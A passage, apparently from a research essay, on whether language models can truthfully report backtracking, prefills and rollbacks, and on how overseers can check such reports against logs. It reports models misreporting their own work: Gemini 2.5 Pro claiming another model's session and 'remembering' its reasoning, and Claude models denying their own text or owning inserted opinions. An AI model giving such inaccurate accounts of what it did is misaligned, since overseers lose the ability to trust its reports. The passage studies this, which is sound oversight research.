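The comparison also has to hold task difficulty constant. On a very hard problem, an accepted answer usually follows many failed attempts, and a model that knew about the verifier could infer this from the problem alone. If the model then said it had needed several attempts, it would probably be right, but its statement would not meet the second requirement of Atkinson and colleagues, because the failed attempts did not cause the statement.

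### Asking the model

A model's answer to "Did you backtrack?" is therefore weak evidence without a log. Models have some ability to detect prefills, but even then a denial carries little information. Suppose 1% of texts contain a prefill, and a model detects 35% of them and never raises a false alarm. If it says all the text is its own, the chance that the text contains a prefill falls only from 1% to about 0.7%. If the model could detect none of them, as may be the case with clean rollbacks, its denial would leave the chance at 1%.

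A model's claim to have backtracked is also weak evidence, because models sometimes claim text they didn't write and deny writing text they did. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful programming session written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed it as its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of the successful sessions that it had written. On questions about ethics and safety, Opus 4.5 often rejected an inserted opinion but treated it as its own mistake, with remarks such as "my previous answer was overthought". A reader would take that for an ordinary correction, even though the model had never given the earlier answer.

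The answer also depends on how someone asks. The document that helped the Qwen model detect injections lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Training can suppress reports as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing internal directions associated with refusal improved detection of injected concepts by about 50%. A default "no" may therefore partly reflect how a company trained the model to talk about itself.

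Some kinds of backtracking leave evidence in the context that a model can report. After an appended correction or a reset, the failed attempt is still there, and an agent that saves a note about what it learned from a failure can read that note. An overseer could check the model's statement against the same text. After a clean rollback, only the program that deleted the tokens has a record of them. Adding that record to the context would let the model answer correctly, but by reading the log rather than remembering the rollback.
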